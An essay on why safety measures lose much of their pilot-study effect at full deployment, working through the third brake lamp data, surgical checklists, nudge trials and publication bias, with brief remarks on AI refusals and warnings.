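# Why safety measures lose effect between pilot studies and universal deployment

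## What a pilot measures and what full deployment delivers

In American fleet trials of the late 1970s, cars with a third brake lamp, mounted high in the centre at the rear, had about 35 per cent fewer rear impacts than cars without one. A few years after the lamp became standard on new passenger cars, the reduction had settled at 4.3 per cent (Kahane and Hertz, 1998, *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps*).

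The lamp is a well-documented case of a common pattern. A government, hospital or company tries a safety measure on a limited group, sees harm fall sharply, extends it to everyone and then finds a much smaller benefit. Researchers in public health and economics call this a scale-up penalty or a voltage drop. It affects devices, checklists, on-screen warnings and official letters. It matters to anyone who must use pilot results to decide on a rollout, including the companies that now add refusals, labels and approval prompts to AI systems.

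A pilot is a trial of a safety measure on a limited group before general rollout. The effect at scale is the difference in harm between a world where everyone has the measure and one where nobody has it. The remaining share is the effect at scale divided by the effect in the pilot. If the remaining share is 30 per cent, the measure has lost 70 per cent of its pilot effect.

### Reading a trial result

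A pilot needs a control group of people, cars or hospitals without the measure to show what would have happened anyway. The best pilots assign the measure at random, so the groups differ only by chance at the start. Weaker pilots compare the same sites before and after introducing the measure, so any other improvement over the same months looks like an effect of the measure.

The World Health Organization piloted its surgical safety checklist, which has 19 items for the operating team to confirm, in eight hospitals around the world. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 per cent of patients before the checklist to 0.8 per cent after, a drop of 0.7 percentage points, or 47 per cent of the starting rate. Ontario's hospitals then adopted checklists within little more than two years. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared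 three months before adoption with three months after at 101 of these hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. Deaths in hospital or within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a drop of 0.06 percentage points, or 8.5 per cent of the starting rate.

The share of the pilot's effect that remained in Ontario is about 9 per cent when measured in percentage points and 18 per cent in relative terms. The first figure is an unfair comparison, because Ontario's starting rate was so low that a fall of 0.7 points would have left almost no deaths. Relative effects usually transfer better between places with different starting risks, but budgeting requires percentage points because they show how many deaths are avoided. A sensible forecast therefore applies the relative effect to the starting rate of the population that will get the measure, which gives the expected fall in percentage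 points.

Both studies' results are estimates. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if a study were repeated many times, 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true effect. For Ontario the odds ratio for death was 0.91, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.03. When deaths are this rare, the odds ratio is roughly the risk afterwards divided by the risk before, so the data are consistent with anything from a 20 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase. Because that range includes zero effect, the reduction was not statistically significant. The range also includes a 15 per cent reduction, so the result does not show that there was no effect. A 47 per cent reduction is far outside the range, so chance in the Ontario data cannot explain the gap.

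### Own coverage and everyone else's

A small pilot and a full deployment measure different quantities, so their results could differ even if both were studied without error in the same people. Here *y*(*a*, *s*) is the average harm to a person, where *a* is 1 if that person has the measure and 0 if not, and *s*, the saturation, is the share of other people who have it. Epidemiologists use the same approach for vaccines. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* (Jia, Boyer and colleagues, 2025) expresses risk as a function of a person's own vaccination, the proportion vaccinated in the group and time.

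A small pilot reaches so few people that *s* stays near 0 for everyone in it. It estimates

*y*(1, near 0) − *y*(0, near 0).

Full deployment delivers

*y*(1, 1) − *y*(0, 0).

A negative result means less harm. If we treat "near 0" as 0 and subtract the first line from the second, *y*(0, 0) cancels, leaving *y*(1, 1) − *y*(1, 0). This is the change in harm to a protected person when everyone else is protected too. A small pilot gives no information about this change, however long it runs and however carefully the researchers randomise, because nobody in it lives at full saturation.

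Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people in 10,000 are injured when nobody has the measure, 60 in 10,000 among the few who have it in a pilot, and 75 in 10,000 when everyone has it. The pilot effect is −40, the effect at scale is −25, and the remaining share is 62.5 per cent. If, late in the rollout, the last people without the measure suffer 90 injuries per 10,000, an analyst who compares them with their protected neighbours gets 75 − 90 = −15. This understates the benefit, because the measure has already reduced injuries from 100 to 90 per 10,000 among people who lack it. The long-run brake lamp figure also compares cars with and without the lamp in the same traffic, so it is not quite an effect at scale either.

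The missing term can also make a measure more effective at full deployment than in its pilot. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that when one teenager leaves social media while friends stay on it, a small effect is weak evidence about what mass adoption did. Felton compares this to a cramped, badly ventilated apartment building full of heavy smokers. One resident who quits still breathes the neighbours' smoke, but if all of them quit, each gains far more. A pilot with one quitter per building would therefore understate the benefit of everyone quitting, and the remaining share would be above 100 per cent.

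Spillover, meaning any effect on people without the measure, can add to the benefit measured in a pilot or reduce it, and researchers need evidence about the specific measure to tell which. Several analyses of COVID-19 vaccination assumed that spillover adds to the benefit, and treated direct protection of the vaccinated as a lower bound on the total. Jia and colleagues tested this assumption in a simulated epidemic. The bound held when vaccine protection, transmission and fatality stayed constant, but could fail once protection waned or the disease became more transmissible or more deadly.

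### Time since first exposure

People also change as they get used to a measure, so harm depends on *t*, the time since first exposure, and we write it as *y*(*a*, *s*, *t*). Without the measure, nobody is exposed, and *t* is just the date of the comparison. An eight-week pilot covers only the first eight weeks, while a deployment runs for years.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, consider algorithms that advise people such as physicians, and split the full effect at time *t* into two parts that add up to it. The immediate effect is what the advice does for someone who sees it for the first time at *t*. The habituation effect, as they call it, is the difference between someone who has had the advice all along and that first-time user. A tool can therefore help new users and do nothing for long-time users, and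 a trial that reports a single average over the whole period will not show this. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance in their review dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated exposure.

The person who responds to a safety measure is often not the person it protects. A physician responds to an alert that protects a patient, and a driver responds to a brake lamp that protects the car in front. The responder's exposure therefore depends on both how widely the measure is deployed and how long it has been in use. A driver who sees the lamp only occasionally when a few thousand cars have it will see hundreds a day when every car does, so a year of a pilot provides far less exposure than a year of full deployment.

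### Causes of the gap

Selection occurs when the studies, sites or people behind a pilot result are unrepresentative. Keen hospitals volunteer for pilots, and researchers and journals tend to publish large effects and leave small ones unpublished.

A novelty effect is the extra response a measure gets because it is new, and it fades as people become familiar with the measure. Habituation, in the stricter psychological sense, is a decline in response to a repeated stimulus that is not caused by tiredness or by a change in beliefs about the risk. For example, someone may stop noticing a warning but still believe the danger is real.

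A warning that ran alone in a pilot shares the screen with all the others in full deployment, so users see more alerts. People pay less attention to alerts when there are many of them, when they repeat, and when a large share are false. This alert fatigue can worsen when a rollout reaches people at low risk, because a smaller share of the alerts they trigger points to a real danger.

Spillover and behavioural adaptation change the setting. With adaptation, people act differently because they know they are protected, warned or blocked. For example, a driver who trusts the brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, and a user whose request is refused may reword it.

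Poorer delivery is the easiest cause to explain. Pilots often have hand-picked staff, close supervision and a budget that the routine service will never have. *A Practical Guide to Designing Scalable Evaluations* (2026), from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, gives the example of a remedial tutoring programme in Ghana. Community volunteers did the teaching and the results were strong, but the government could not easily sustain the cost of hiring them, and the version feasible for national adoption was led by ordinary teachers. The guide advises working out how the full programme would recruit its staff, identifying everyone acceptable under those rules, and drawing the pilot's staff from that pool at random.

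*Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?* (von Klinggraeff, Pfledderer and colleagues, 2024) compared pilots with later, larger trials of the same programmes against smoking, heavy drinking, violence and sexually transmitted infection, using data from 47 usable pairs. It looked for advantages such as expert staff, extra support or a more favourable setting. Where the pilot had an advantage that the larger trial dropped, the effect fell by an average of 0.38 standard deviations of the outcome. Where the study found no such advantage, the effect still fell by 0.24, and the larger trials kept only a third to a half of the pilot effect. Losing these advantages seems to make the drop worse, but most of it would probably have happened anyway.

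### True and apparent decline

In a true decline, the measure worked as well as the pilot indicated, and then its effect shrank because of habituation, alert fatigue, poorer delivery or harmful spillovers. In an apparent decline, the pilot figure was too high from the start, at least as an estimate for the wider population. The rollout exposed this error, which comes mainly from selection.

Nudges, small changes to letters, forms or choices that steer behaviour without force, can appear to lose effect at scale even if the public responds to them as much as before. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compared nudge trials from academic journals with every eligible trial by two American teams that work with government. The journal trials raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 33.5 per cent, against 1.4 points, or 8.1 per cent,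 for the two teams. Publication bias, made worse by small samples, could account for the entire difference. The two sets also tested different nudges, and differences such as personal contact versus a letter explain part of the gap.

The surgical checklist is harder to classify. *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019) presents both sides of the dispute. Urbach and Dimick attributed the large early effects to selection. They thought it implausible that a list of mostly existing requirements could halve deaths, and noted that the striking results came from before-and-after studies and from the hospitals or patients for whom staff had completed the programme. Alex Haynes, first author of the pilot report, and Atul Gawande blamed implementation. They pointed to Scotland, where a carefully supported rollout coincided with a 39 per cent fall in surgical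 deaths and no similar fall among patients who had no operation.

Haynes and Gawande also objected that Ontario's figures included minor outpatient surgery, where deaths are rare. The objection is weak, because mortality among Ontario's inpatients alone shows nearly the same relative change, from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent. Ontario's hospitals also did more than hand out forms, since 97 of the 101 ran a special intervention or educational programme. But Ontario's high reported compliance is weak evidence that staff used the checklist well. In England, a mandate without support led to near-complete paperwork but inconsistent practice. Both explanations probably hold in part, and the published comparisons cannot show how much of the loss each accounts for.

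The distinction matters because the two kinds of decline need different remedies. Spending on training, fewer false alarms or a redesigned warning may partly reverse a true decline. It can't reverse an apparent one, because the missing benefit never existed. In that case, the right response is to lower the forecast, and perhaps to run a larger pilot on more typical sites before committing to the rollout.

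### When effects hold, and how to estimate the share that remains

Interventions often lose effect when they are scaled up, but the size of the loss varies and some improve. In *How effective are physical activity interventions when they are scaled-up*, Lane, McCrabb and colleagues (2021) calculated the share of the original effect that remained after expansion for six exercise programmes with comparable measures before and after. The median was 58.8 per cent, but the range ran from 25 to 132 per cent, so at least one programme did better at scale than in its trial. Technology can also improve during a rollout. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* puts the effectiveness of automatic emergency braking at 46 per cent for cars of model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent for those of 2021 to 2023. Such a system can brake without waiting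 for the driver to notice a warning, so its effect depends less on whether drivers become habituated to warnings.

A single discount for all safety measures would therefore mislead. An estimate for one particular measure takes six steps:

1. Put the pilot result and any later result on one scale, for the same kind of harm.
2. Correct the pilot result for selection, so that the later steps do not try to explain a loss that never happened.
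3. Measure how the response changes with repeated exposure.
4. Count the alerts and false alarms that people will face after rollout.
5. Estimate what changes once everyone has the measure, including spillover and behavioural adaptation.
6. Design the next trial and the rollout itself so that any decline shows, for instance with a holdback, a randomly chosen group that stays without the measure.

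Researchers can check these steps against years of follow-up data in vehicle safety and medicine. They have much less data on AI refusals, content labels, uncertainty warnings and approval prompts, so the result for those measures will be a forecast with a wide range.

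## Put both results on one scale: the third brake lamp

Writers on the third brake lamp did not always compare trial results and later results on the same scale. *The High Mounted Brake Lamp* (Mortimer, 1999) compared an expected 50 per cent cut in rear-end collisions with an actual cut of 4 per cent and called the difference disturbing. But the 50 per cent applied only to crashes in which the driver in front was braking, while the 4 per cent covered every crash in which another vehicle hit a car from behind. Mortimer's figures imply that the lamp kept a twelfth of its effect. On a common scale it kept about an eighth, which is still a very large loss.

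The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, measured the third brake lamp's effect on crashes from the first trials until the mid-1990s and published its crash counts. Anyone can use those counts to recalculate the effect, see when most of the decline occurred and rule out some explanations for it.

### The trials and the 1983 forecast

The lamp lights only when the driver brakes, and it sits close to where a following driver is already looking. It shortened following drivers' reaction times by 0.11 seconds, according to Kahane and Hertz. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels about 3 metres in that time.

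NHTSA's first large field trial began in 1975 with some 2,100 taxis around Washington, D.C. (*Rear Guard*, TR News, 1989). One group of taxis had the centre lamp. Another had two high-mounted brake and turn lamps, a third had low lamps that separated the running lights from the brake and turn signals, and the rest kept their original lights. Drivers reported every crash and whether they had been braking when the other vehicle hit them. NHTSA called the crashes in which they had been braking "relevant", because the lamp can only help when it is lit. Taxis with the centre lamp had 54 per cent fewer relevant crashes per million miles than taxis with the original lights (Kahane, *An Evaluation of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps Based on 1987 Data*, 1989).

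Reilly, Kurke and Buckenmaier (1981), in *Validation of the Reduction of Rear-End Collisions by a High-Mounted Auxiliary Stoplamp*, repeated the test with 5,400 telephone-company cars, half of them with the lamp. Over 12 months and 55 million miles, the lamp reduced relevant crashes by 53 per cent. In New York, Rausch, Wong and Kirkpatrick (1981), in *A field test of two single center, high mounted brake light systems*, also found that the lamp roughly halved collisions. Kahane puts their average reduction at 51 per cent of relevant crashes.

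In October 1983 NHTSA rounded these results down to 50 per cent for its official forecast and required the lamp on all new passenger cars from September 1985.

### From relevant crashes to all rear impacts

Police reports seldom record whether the driver in front was braking, so every later study counted all rear impacts. To compare the trials with those studies, we need the share of rear impacts in which the driver in front was braking. In the trials, it was 67 per cent.

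Take 100 rear impacts among cars without the lamp. In 67 of them the driver was braking, and the lamp would prevent 53 per cent of those, or about 35. It would prevent none of the other 33, because it would not have been lit. So

0.67 × 0.53 ≈ 0.355,

and a 53 per cent reduction in relevant crashes is a reduction of about 35 per cent in all rear impacts. On the same basis the Washington result becomes 36 per cent, the New York result 34 per cent and the official forecast 33 per cent. The number of crashes prevented is the same on either scale.

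The two-thirds share is an estimate from taxis and company cars, and it might not hold for the whole country. Kahane and Hertz found that in Florida's nonfatal rear impacts, 73 per cent of the cars in front were stopped, slowing or turning. This is only a rough check, but the figure is close enough to 67 per cent for the conversion to be usable.

Automotive Fleet's *Hotline News* (1983) left out the qualification about braking and reported that the trials had reduced rear-end collisions by 50 to 58 per cent. A fleet manager who took that literally would have expected the lamp to prevent one and a half times as many crashes as the trials supported.

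### Measuring the effect without a control group

After 1985 every new car had the lamp, so there was no control fleet. State crash files list the cars in each crash by model year, but not the miles those cars travelled. NHTSA's analysts therefore used other kinds of crash as a measure of exposure. The lamp should have little effect on head-on crashes, side impacts or crashes in which the car itself runs into something. If 1986 cars have 13 per cent more of those crashes than 1985 cars, they should also have about 13 per cent more rear impacts, unless the lamp has an effect.

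Kahane and Hertz work the method through with Florida's crashes in 1987:

| Model year | Rear impacts | Other crashes | Rear impacts per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985, without the lamp | 6,773 | 22,959 | 29.5 |
| 1986, with the lamp | 7,161 | 25,989 | 27.6 |

The 1986 cars had more rear impacts in absolute terms, but they also had more crashes of every other kind. Their exposure was 25,989 / 22,959 = 1.132 times that of the 1985 cars, so without the lamp we would expect 1.132 × 6,773 = 7,667 rear impacts. The actual number was 7,161, which is 6.6 per cent lower. The same answer comes from dividing one ratio by the other:

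1 − (7,161 / 25,989) / (6,773 / 22,959) = 0.066.

This ratio of ratios needs no mileage data, but it misses spillover to cars without the lamp. In a line of three cars, for example, the last driver may see the first car's lamp through the windows of the middle car, which has no lamp, and brake in time to avoid hitting it.

Kahane (1987), in *The Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps*, had already applied the method to police reports from 50 areas of the country in the summer of 1986. The raw reduction was 13.5 per cent. About a tenth of the 1985 cars also had the lamp, mostly because their owners had bought a kit, so the comparison group was already partly protected. Correcting for that raised the estimate to 14.8 per cent. Because the sample was small, the 95 per cent interval was at least as wide as about 7 to 22 per cent.

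### The vehicle-age error

The Florida table compares 1986 cars with cars only one year older. Comparing them with still older cars makes the lamp look useless and then harmful. The 7 per cent reduction against 1985 cars shrinks to 4 per cent against 1984 cars, then becomes a 2 per cent increase against 1983 cars and a 20 per cent increase against 1980 cars.

The reason is that rear impacts make up a smaller share of crashes as cars age. In Florida the share was 23.5 per cent for two-year-old cars and 20.8 per cent for seven-year-old cars. Kahane and Hertz suggest that ageing cars pass to younger and more aggressive drivers, who have more frontal and single-vehicle crashes, or to places with less traffic. Owners may also not report minor damage to an old car. Whatever the cause, comparing new cars with old ones makes the lamp look less effective than it is.

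Kahane's 1989 evaluation, which covered 11 states, corrected for this with a straight line. For Florida the line was

*y* = 14.09 − 4.88*x*,

where *x* is the age gap in years between the two groups of cars and *y* is the apparent reduction in rear impacts, in per cent. At a gap of zero the reduction is 14.1 per cent, and Kahane took that as the effect of the lamp in Florida, before allowing for the kits. The average over all 11 states, with that allowance, was 11.3 per cent.

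A straight line applies the same correction for every year of ageing. Kahane and Hertz later fitted a curve to ten years of data and found that the mix of crashes barely changes while a car is nearly new. The change then rises to between 4 and 5 per cent a year in middle age and slows again after about ten years. In 1987 the cars on either side of the changeover were at most three years old, so the straight line corrected them far too much. For Florida's 1985 and 1986 cars, it adds nearly 5 percentage points to the raw reduction of 7 per cent, while the curve adds only about 1.

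Kahane and Hertz applied the better correction to data from eight states and put the 1987 effect at 8.5 per cent. The age correction therefore accounts for about 2.8 points of the apparent 7-point fall after the rollout, from the old figure of 11.3 per cent to the later 4.3. Transport Canada estimated the 1987 effect at 10.5 per cent, but it used similar methods, so its estimate may contain a similar error and does little to support the 11.3 per cent figure.

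Leaving out the correction would have caused the opposite error, an estimate that was too low. J. Theeuwes, a researcher in the Netherlands, made this error, arguing that nobody had convincingly explained the age pattern. Kahane and Hertz replied that a pattern can bias a comparison whether or not anyone understands it. They also tested their method on pairs of model years in which both or neither had the lamp, where a sound method should find no difference. On average, it found a false effect of 0.2 per cent, which made the lamp look worse.

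### When the loss occurred

All the results can now go into one table. The figures are percentage reductions, and the two-thirds share links the columns.

| Evidence | Relevant crashes | All rear impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Washington taxis | 54 | 36 |
| Telephone-company cars, Reilly and colleagues | 53 | 35 |
| New York taxis, Rausch and colleagues | 51 | 34 |
| Official forecast, 1983 | 50 | 33 |
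| Summer 1986, Kahane | 22 | 15 |
| 1987, first estimate, Kahane | 17 | 11.3 |
| 1987, corrected, Kahane and Hertz | 13 | 8.5 |
| 1989–95, Kahane and Hertz | 6 | 4.3 |

The lamp's effect fell from 35 to 4.3 per cent, a loss of about 31 percentage points. About 26 of those points were lost by 1987, when only a quarter of American cars had the lamp, and about 4 more between 1987 and 1989. The lamp therefore kept 24 per cent of its original effect in 1987 and 12 per cent in the long run.

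Most of the lamp's loss of effect came before the first full year of reliable national data, which fits poorly with the usual explanation that drivers slowly got used to it.

### The loss before 1987

Chance probably does not explain the 26-point drop, even though the trials were small. The summer 1986 data included 1,571 lamp-equipped cars with rear damage, which Kahane and Hertz describe as 15 times the number in the trials, so the trials must have had about 105. If the control cars covered the same distance, a 35 per cent reduction based on so few crashes has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 17 to 49 per cent, and even the lower end is twice the 1987 estimate.

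Small trials that attract attention also tend to overstate effects. In Washington the centre lamp had done better than two other designs, and the measured effect of the best design in a comparison is usually too large. But the telephone-company trial tested the centre lamp again, on other cars and in four regions of the country, and the result was almost the same.

A better explanation may be that the studies counted different kinds of crash. The trials included every bump that drivers reported, even those that did no damage. The later studies used police reports, which usually require damage of at least several hundred dollars. If the lamp were best at preventing the lightest bumps, leaving them out would reduce its measured effect. But there is no sign in the police data that the lamp worked better in lighter crashes. In 1989–95 the reduction was about 4 per cent both in crashes with injuries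 and in those with property damage only. If anything, it was larger when a car needed towing (4.7 per cent) than when none did (3.0 per cent). The lamp had little or no effect on fatal crashes, but many of those involve very high speeds or a heavy truck. The police data leave out bumps too small to report, so the different counts may still explain part of the loss.

The trial fleets were unusual too, but mostly in ways that should have lowered the result. Taxis drive mainly in cities, where there are many traffic lights, and in 1989–95 the lamp reduced rear impacts by only 1.8 per cent at signals, compared with 6.1 per cent elsewhere. Trials with company cars, which are closer to ordinary traffic, produced the same result as those with taxis. More importantly, the drivers who responded to the lamp were the ordinary motorists behind the fleet vehicles.

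Mortimer blamed the lamp itself. He argued that there was no good evidence for mounting it high, that the regulator had overridden an engineering standard on brightness, and that no valid theory of driver behaviour supported it. Those criticisms might explain why a lamp does little, but not why it did so well in three trials.

That leaves the lamp's rarity. NHTSA's trials put it on just over 3,000 cars, so most drivers who came up behind one of them had probably never seen the lamp before, even in the last month of a trial. By the middle of 1986, suppliers had made or imported about 4 million kits for older cars, and new cars were also leaving the factory with the lamp. Most of the lamp's novelty had therefore worn off before anyone measured its effect nationally.

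The timing fits, and the other explanations are weak or incomplete, but the case for novelty is indirect. To explain the whole loss, novelty would have to make an unfamiliar lamp four times as effective as one that drivers saw on every fourth car. A mixture of novelty and the uncounted small bumps seems more likely, though the published figures are not enough to work out the proportions.

### The loss after 1987

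Kahane and Hertz estimate the lamp's effect at 8.5 per cent in 1987 (95 per cent interval 6.1 to 10.9), 7.2 per cent in 1988 (4.8 to 9.5) and 4.3 per cent in 1989–95 (2.9 to 5.8). On these figures, the fall from 1987 to 1989–95 is too large to be due to chance.

The effect stopped falling in 1989, even though the share of cars with the lamp kept rising, from a quarter in 1987 to more than half by 1995. The estimates for 1989–95 do slope downwards by about a quarter of a point a year, but the slope is not statistically significant. If the effect fell because the lamps stood out less as they became more common, drivers must have got used to them quickly. That is plausible, since a commuter in 1987 would have seen the lamp many times on every trip.

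Light trucks provide a separate test of whether the lamp's larger early effect came from novelty. Pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles got the lamp between model years 1991 and 1994, when drivers had been seeing it on cars for years. If novelty was the cause, the effect for trucks should have started at the long-run level. The estimated reduction for trucks in 1994–96 was 5.0 per cent, as expected, but the interval runs from 0.3 to 9.4 per cent, so it also includes the 8.5 per cent reduction for cars in 1987. About half of the truck estimate comes from the correction for vehicle age.

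If novelty were all that mattered, the lamp should have done best in 1986, its first year on the market. But Kahane and Hertz put the reduction that year at 5.1 per cent (2.5 to 7.7), well below 1987 and close to the long-run level. They call this the one finding that differs from expectations, and they do not explain it. With their wider error margins, the difference between 1986 and 1987 falls just short of statistical significance, so it may be noise, which could as easily have raised the 1987 figure as lowered the 1986 one.

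An appendix to Kahane and Hertz's study repeats the estimates with a simpler method that needs no age curve, because it compares cars of the same age in neighbouring calendar years. With this method, the reductions are 5.0 per cent in 1986, 6.9 in 1987, 4.4 in 1988 and 4.8 for 1989–95. The gap between 1987 and the later years shrinks to about 2 points and is no longer statistically significant. The first three years average 5.4 per cent, only slightly above the 4.8 per cent for 1989–95. Kahane and Hertz consider their main estimates more accurate, and the simpler method discards much of the data. Still, the decline after 1987 could be anything from about 4 points to almost nothing.

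Farmer (1996), in *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps*, used insurance claims instead of police reports to compare 1985 cars with 1986 cars over the years 1986 to 1991. He found 5 per cent fewer rear-end collisions than expected. The effect shrank from year to year, except in 1991, but the changes were small compared with the sampling error. Farmer concluded that any novelty effect was too weak for his data to detect. Kahane and Hertz found almost the same average effect, 5.1 per cent, over 1986–95.

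The strongest sign that drivers' responses changed comes from collisions involving three or more vehicles. In 1987 the lamp reduced rear impacts by 14.6 per cent in these crashes and by 9.8 per cent in two-vehicle crashes. By 1989–95 the order had reversed, with reductions of 2.5 per cent in the larger collisions and 5.5 per cent in the two-vehicle ones. The age correction makes the 1987 figures too high, but that error should affect both kinds of crash and would not obviously reverse their order. Kahane and Hertz suggest that a driver can hardly miss a lamp directly ahead but can easily ignore one two cars away. They also suggest that tall vans, sport utility vehicles and tinted glass, which were becoming more common, blocked more drivers' view of the lamp.

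### A small effect that still paid

The lamp was still worth its cost, even though the forecast of its effect was nearly eight times too high. It cost $13.60 per vehicle over the vehicle's life, or about $206 million a year for all new cars and light trucks. Kahane and Hertz calculated that, with an effect of 4.3 per cent, it would prevent $655 million of property damage and 58,000 to 70,000 injuries a year once every car and light truck had one (all sums in 1994 dollars). That is $3.18 of property damage avoided for each dollar spent. An effect of only about 1.4 per cent would have covered the lamp's cost in property damage alone.

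The official forecast was also much closer for savings than for the effect. In 1983, NHTSA predicted savings of $434 million a year. If that sum was in 1982 dollars, like the cost estimates beside it, it comes to about $666 million in 1994 dollars, almost the same as the later estimate of $655 million. The analysts had overestimated the effect, but they had also underestimated rear impacts and repair bills and assumed no benefit on rural roads. The later estimate also includes light trucks. Anyone who checked only the total savings would have found the forecast nearly perfect and missed the loss of seven-eighths of the trial effect.

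## Correct the pilot result for selection

The brake lamp's trial result was unusually reliable because two other teams repeated the first trial and got nearly the same figure. Governments and companies receive most pilot results without that check, and often receive them because the results looked good. Researchers publish the most impressive results, and organisations adopt the measures that produced them. The hospitals, cities or companies that agree to host a trial differ from those that refuse, and the people who take part differ from those whom the measure will eventually cover. Each kind of selection can inflate the pilot result and so make the measure appear to lose effect at rollout.

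### Why a significant result from a weak trial is too large

Suppose a warning prevents 2 injuries per 1,000 people, and a trial estimates this effect with a standard error of 2, meaning that chance typically moves the estimate about 2 away from the true effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means an estimate of at least 3.92. The trial can therefore find a significant benefit only if chance makes its estimate roughly twice the true effect or more.

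If 100 teams ran this trial, about 17 would get a significant result, and their estimates would average

2 + 2 × (0.252 / 0.169) ≈ 5.

The threshold lies 0.96 standard errors above the true effect. The height of the normal curve at that distance is 0.252, and the area beyond it is 0.169, which is why about 17 of the 100 estimates pass. The other 83 would average about 1.4, and all 100 would average 2, which is the true effect. The exaggeration therefore comes from keeping the 17 and discarding the 83, not from any team's mistake. A forecast based on the 17 would be 5 injuries prevented per 1,000 people, but a later count would show 2. The warning would appear to have kept only 40 per cent of its effect, although its effect had not changed.

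*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls this factor of 2.5 the exaggeration ratio. The ratio depends on the trial's power, the chance that it yields a significant result, which is 17 per cent here. At 80 per cent power the ratio falls to 1.12, but the trial in the example would need about eight times as many people to reach that power. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) warns that demanding stronger evidence from a trial of the same size makes the exaggeration worse. Lowering the significance level from the usual 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would raise the average significant estimate in the example from 5 to about 6.4.

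*The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) estimates that the median power of 23,747 randomised trials in the Cochrane database of medical reviews was 13 per cent. When a trial with that little power reaches significance, it overstates the effect by an average factor of 2.9. But a reader of a single result doesn't know the trial's power, and a significant result is some evidence that the effect was large. Allowing for that, van Zwet and colleagues expect a barely significant result to be about 1.7 times too large.

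An inflated estimate can also make the next trial too small. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) gives the example of a drug that seems to cut the rate of a bad outcome by 35 per cent. Its developers calculate that 500 patients will be enough to confirm this. But the true cut is 8 per cent, so 500 patients are far too few, the second trial finds no significant effect, and everyone concludes that the first result failed to replicate. Similarly, a team that believed the estimate of 5 for the warning and wanted 80 per cent power would make its second trial only a quarter larger than the first, and would have about one chance in five of a significant result.

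Selection can inflate an estimate even when no journal is involved. If a company tests five equally good warnings in separate trials of this size and launches the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 4.3, although the true effect is 2.

### Publication bias in nudge trials

DellaVigna and Linos also estimated how much of the gap between the effects of nudges in journals (8.7 percentage points) and in government (1.4 points) comes from selective publication. The two government teams had kept a record of every trial, whatever its result, so the comparison could include 126 of their randomised trials, with 23 million people. The journal sample had 26 trials with about half a million people. Both samples were limited to trials with a control group and a yes-or-no outcome, and excluded financial incentives and changes to the default option.

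The median group that received a nudge had 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the government trials. A nudge therefore had to raise take-up by 6.3 percentage points for the median journal trial to detect it reliably, compared with 0.8 points for the median government trial. Among the journal trials, those with less statistical power reported larger effects, as one would expect if low-powered trials that found small effects went unpublished. The government trials showed no such pattern. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that researchers wrote up and published only about one in ten trials that had no significant result.

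In the 2022 published version of their study, publication bias no longer accounts for the whole gap. In the model, selective publication, made worse by low power, accounts for about 70 per cent of it, and differences between the nudges account for most of the rest. So about 5 of the 7.3 points between the two averages probably never reflected a real effect. Some of the other 2 may be a real loss of effect for anyone who pilots a nudge in person and then rolls it out by letter.

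The ratio of 1.4 to 8.7, or 16 per cent, is not a valid correction for any particular measure. The government teams did not repeat the journal nudges, so the comparison has no matched pairs of pilot and rollout. Journals may also favour ideas that are truly better, and those would work again elsewhere. DellaVigna and Linos could not separate the effect of better ideas from that of luck, although the pattern among the weak trials suggests that luck played a large part.

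People who know the published results tend to expect too large an effect. When DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and practitioners to predict the average effect of the government nudges, the median forecast was 4 points. Practitioners who worked on nudges came much closer, with a median of 1.95 points.

### Narrow outcomes and willing people

*Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for part of the same gap. A nudge may change where or when people do something without making more of them do it. Researchers who measure only one place or the first few days count this substitution as a gain.

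They tested this at UCLA Health, a large Californian healthcare provider, with text messages reminding patients to book a COVID-19 vaccination there. The first trial had 187,134 patients, and a state register recorded who had received a vaccine anywhere in California. The figures below are the percentage-point increases due to the first reminder.

| Outcome | Shorter follow-up | Longer follow-up |
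|---|---|---|
| Booked an appointment at UCLA Health | 4.4 (six days) | 3.0 (four weeks) |
| Vaccinated at UCLA Health | 2.8 (four weeks) | 2.8 (eight weeks) |
| Vaccinated anywhere in California | 1.0 (four weeks) | 0.5 (eight weeks) |

At four weeks, nearly two-thirds of the extra vaccinations at UCLA Health would otherwise have happened elsewhere in California. By eight weeks, many patients who got no reminder had also been vaccinated, and the statewide difference was no longer statistically significant. An official who used the 2.8 points to forecast extra vaccinations across the state would have overestimated them by a factor of more than five, even if patients responded exactly as they did in the trial. The reminder still had some value, because earlier vaccination helps during an epidemic.

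Substitution does not always occur. Saccardo and colleagues found none in a later trial of booster reminders, possibly because the messages sent people to a pharmacy chain that most of them already used. For a safety measure, the equivalent mistake is to count harm only where the measure operates, which misses any harm that moves elsewhere, for instance when a user refused by one AI model asks another.

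The same study also looked at how willing people were to act without a nudge. Across 123 trials from journals and government, nudges had the largest effect where about 30 per cent of the control group acted. They made little difference where hardly anyone did, perhaps because people were opposed to acting, and had less effect where most people did because few were left to persuade. The UCLA reminders had a larger effect on patients with a recent flu vaccination. A second reminder, sent to people who had not responded to the first, raised vaccinations at UCLA Health by only 0.8 points.

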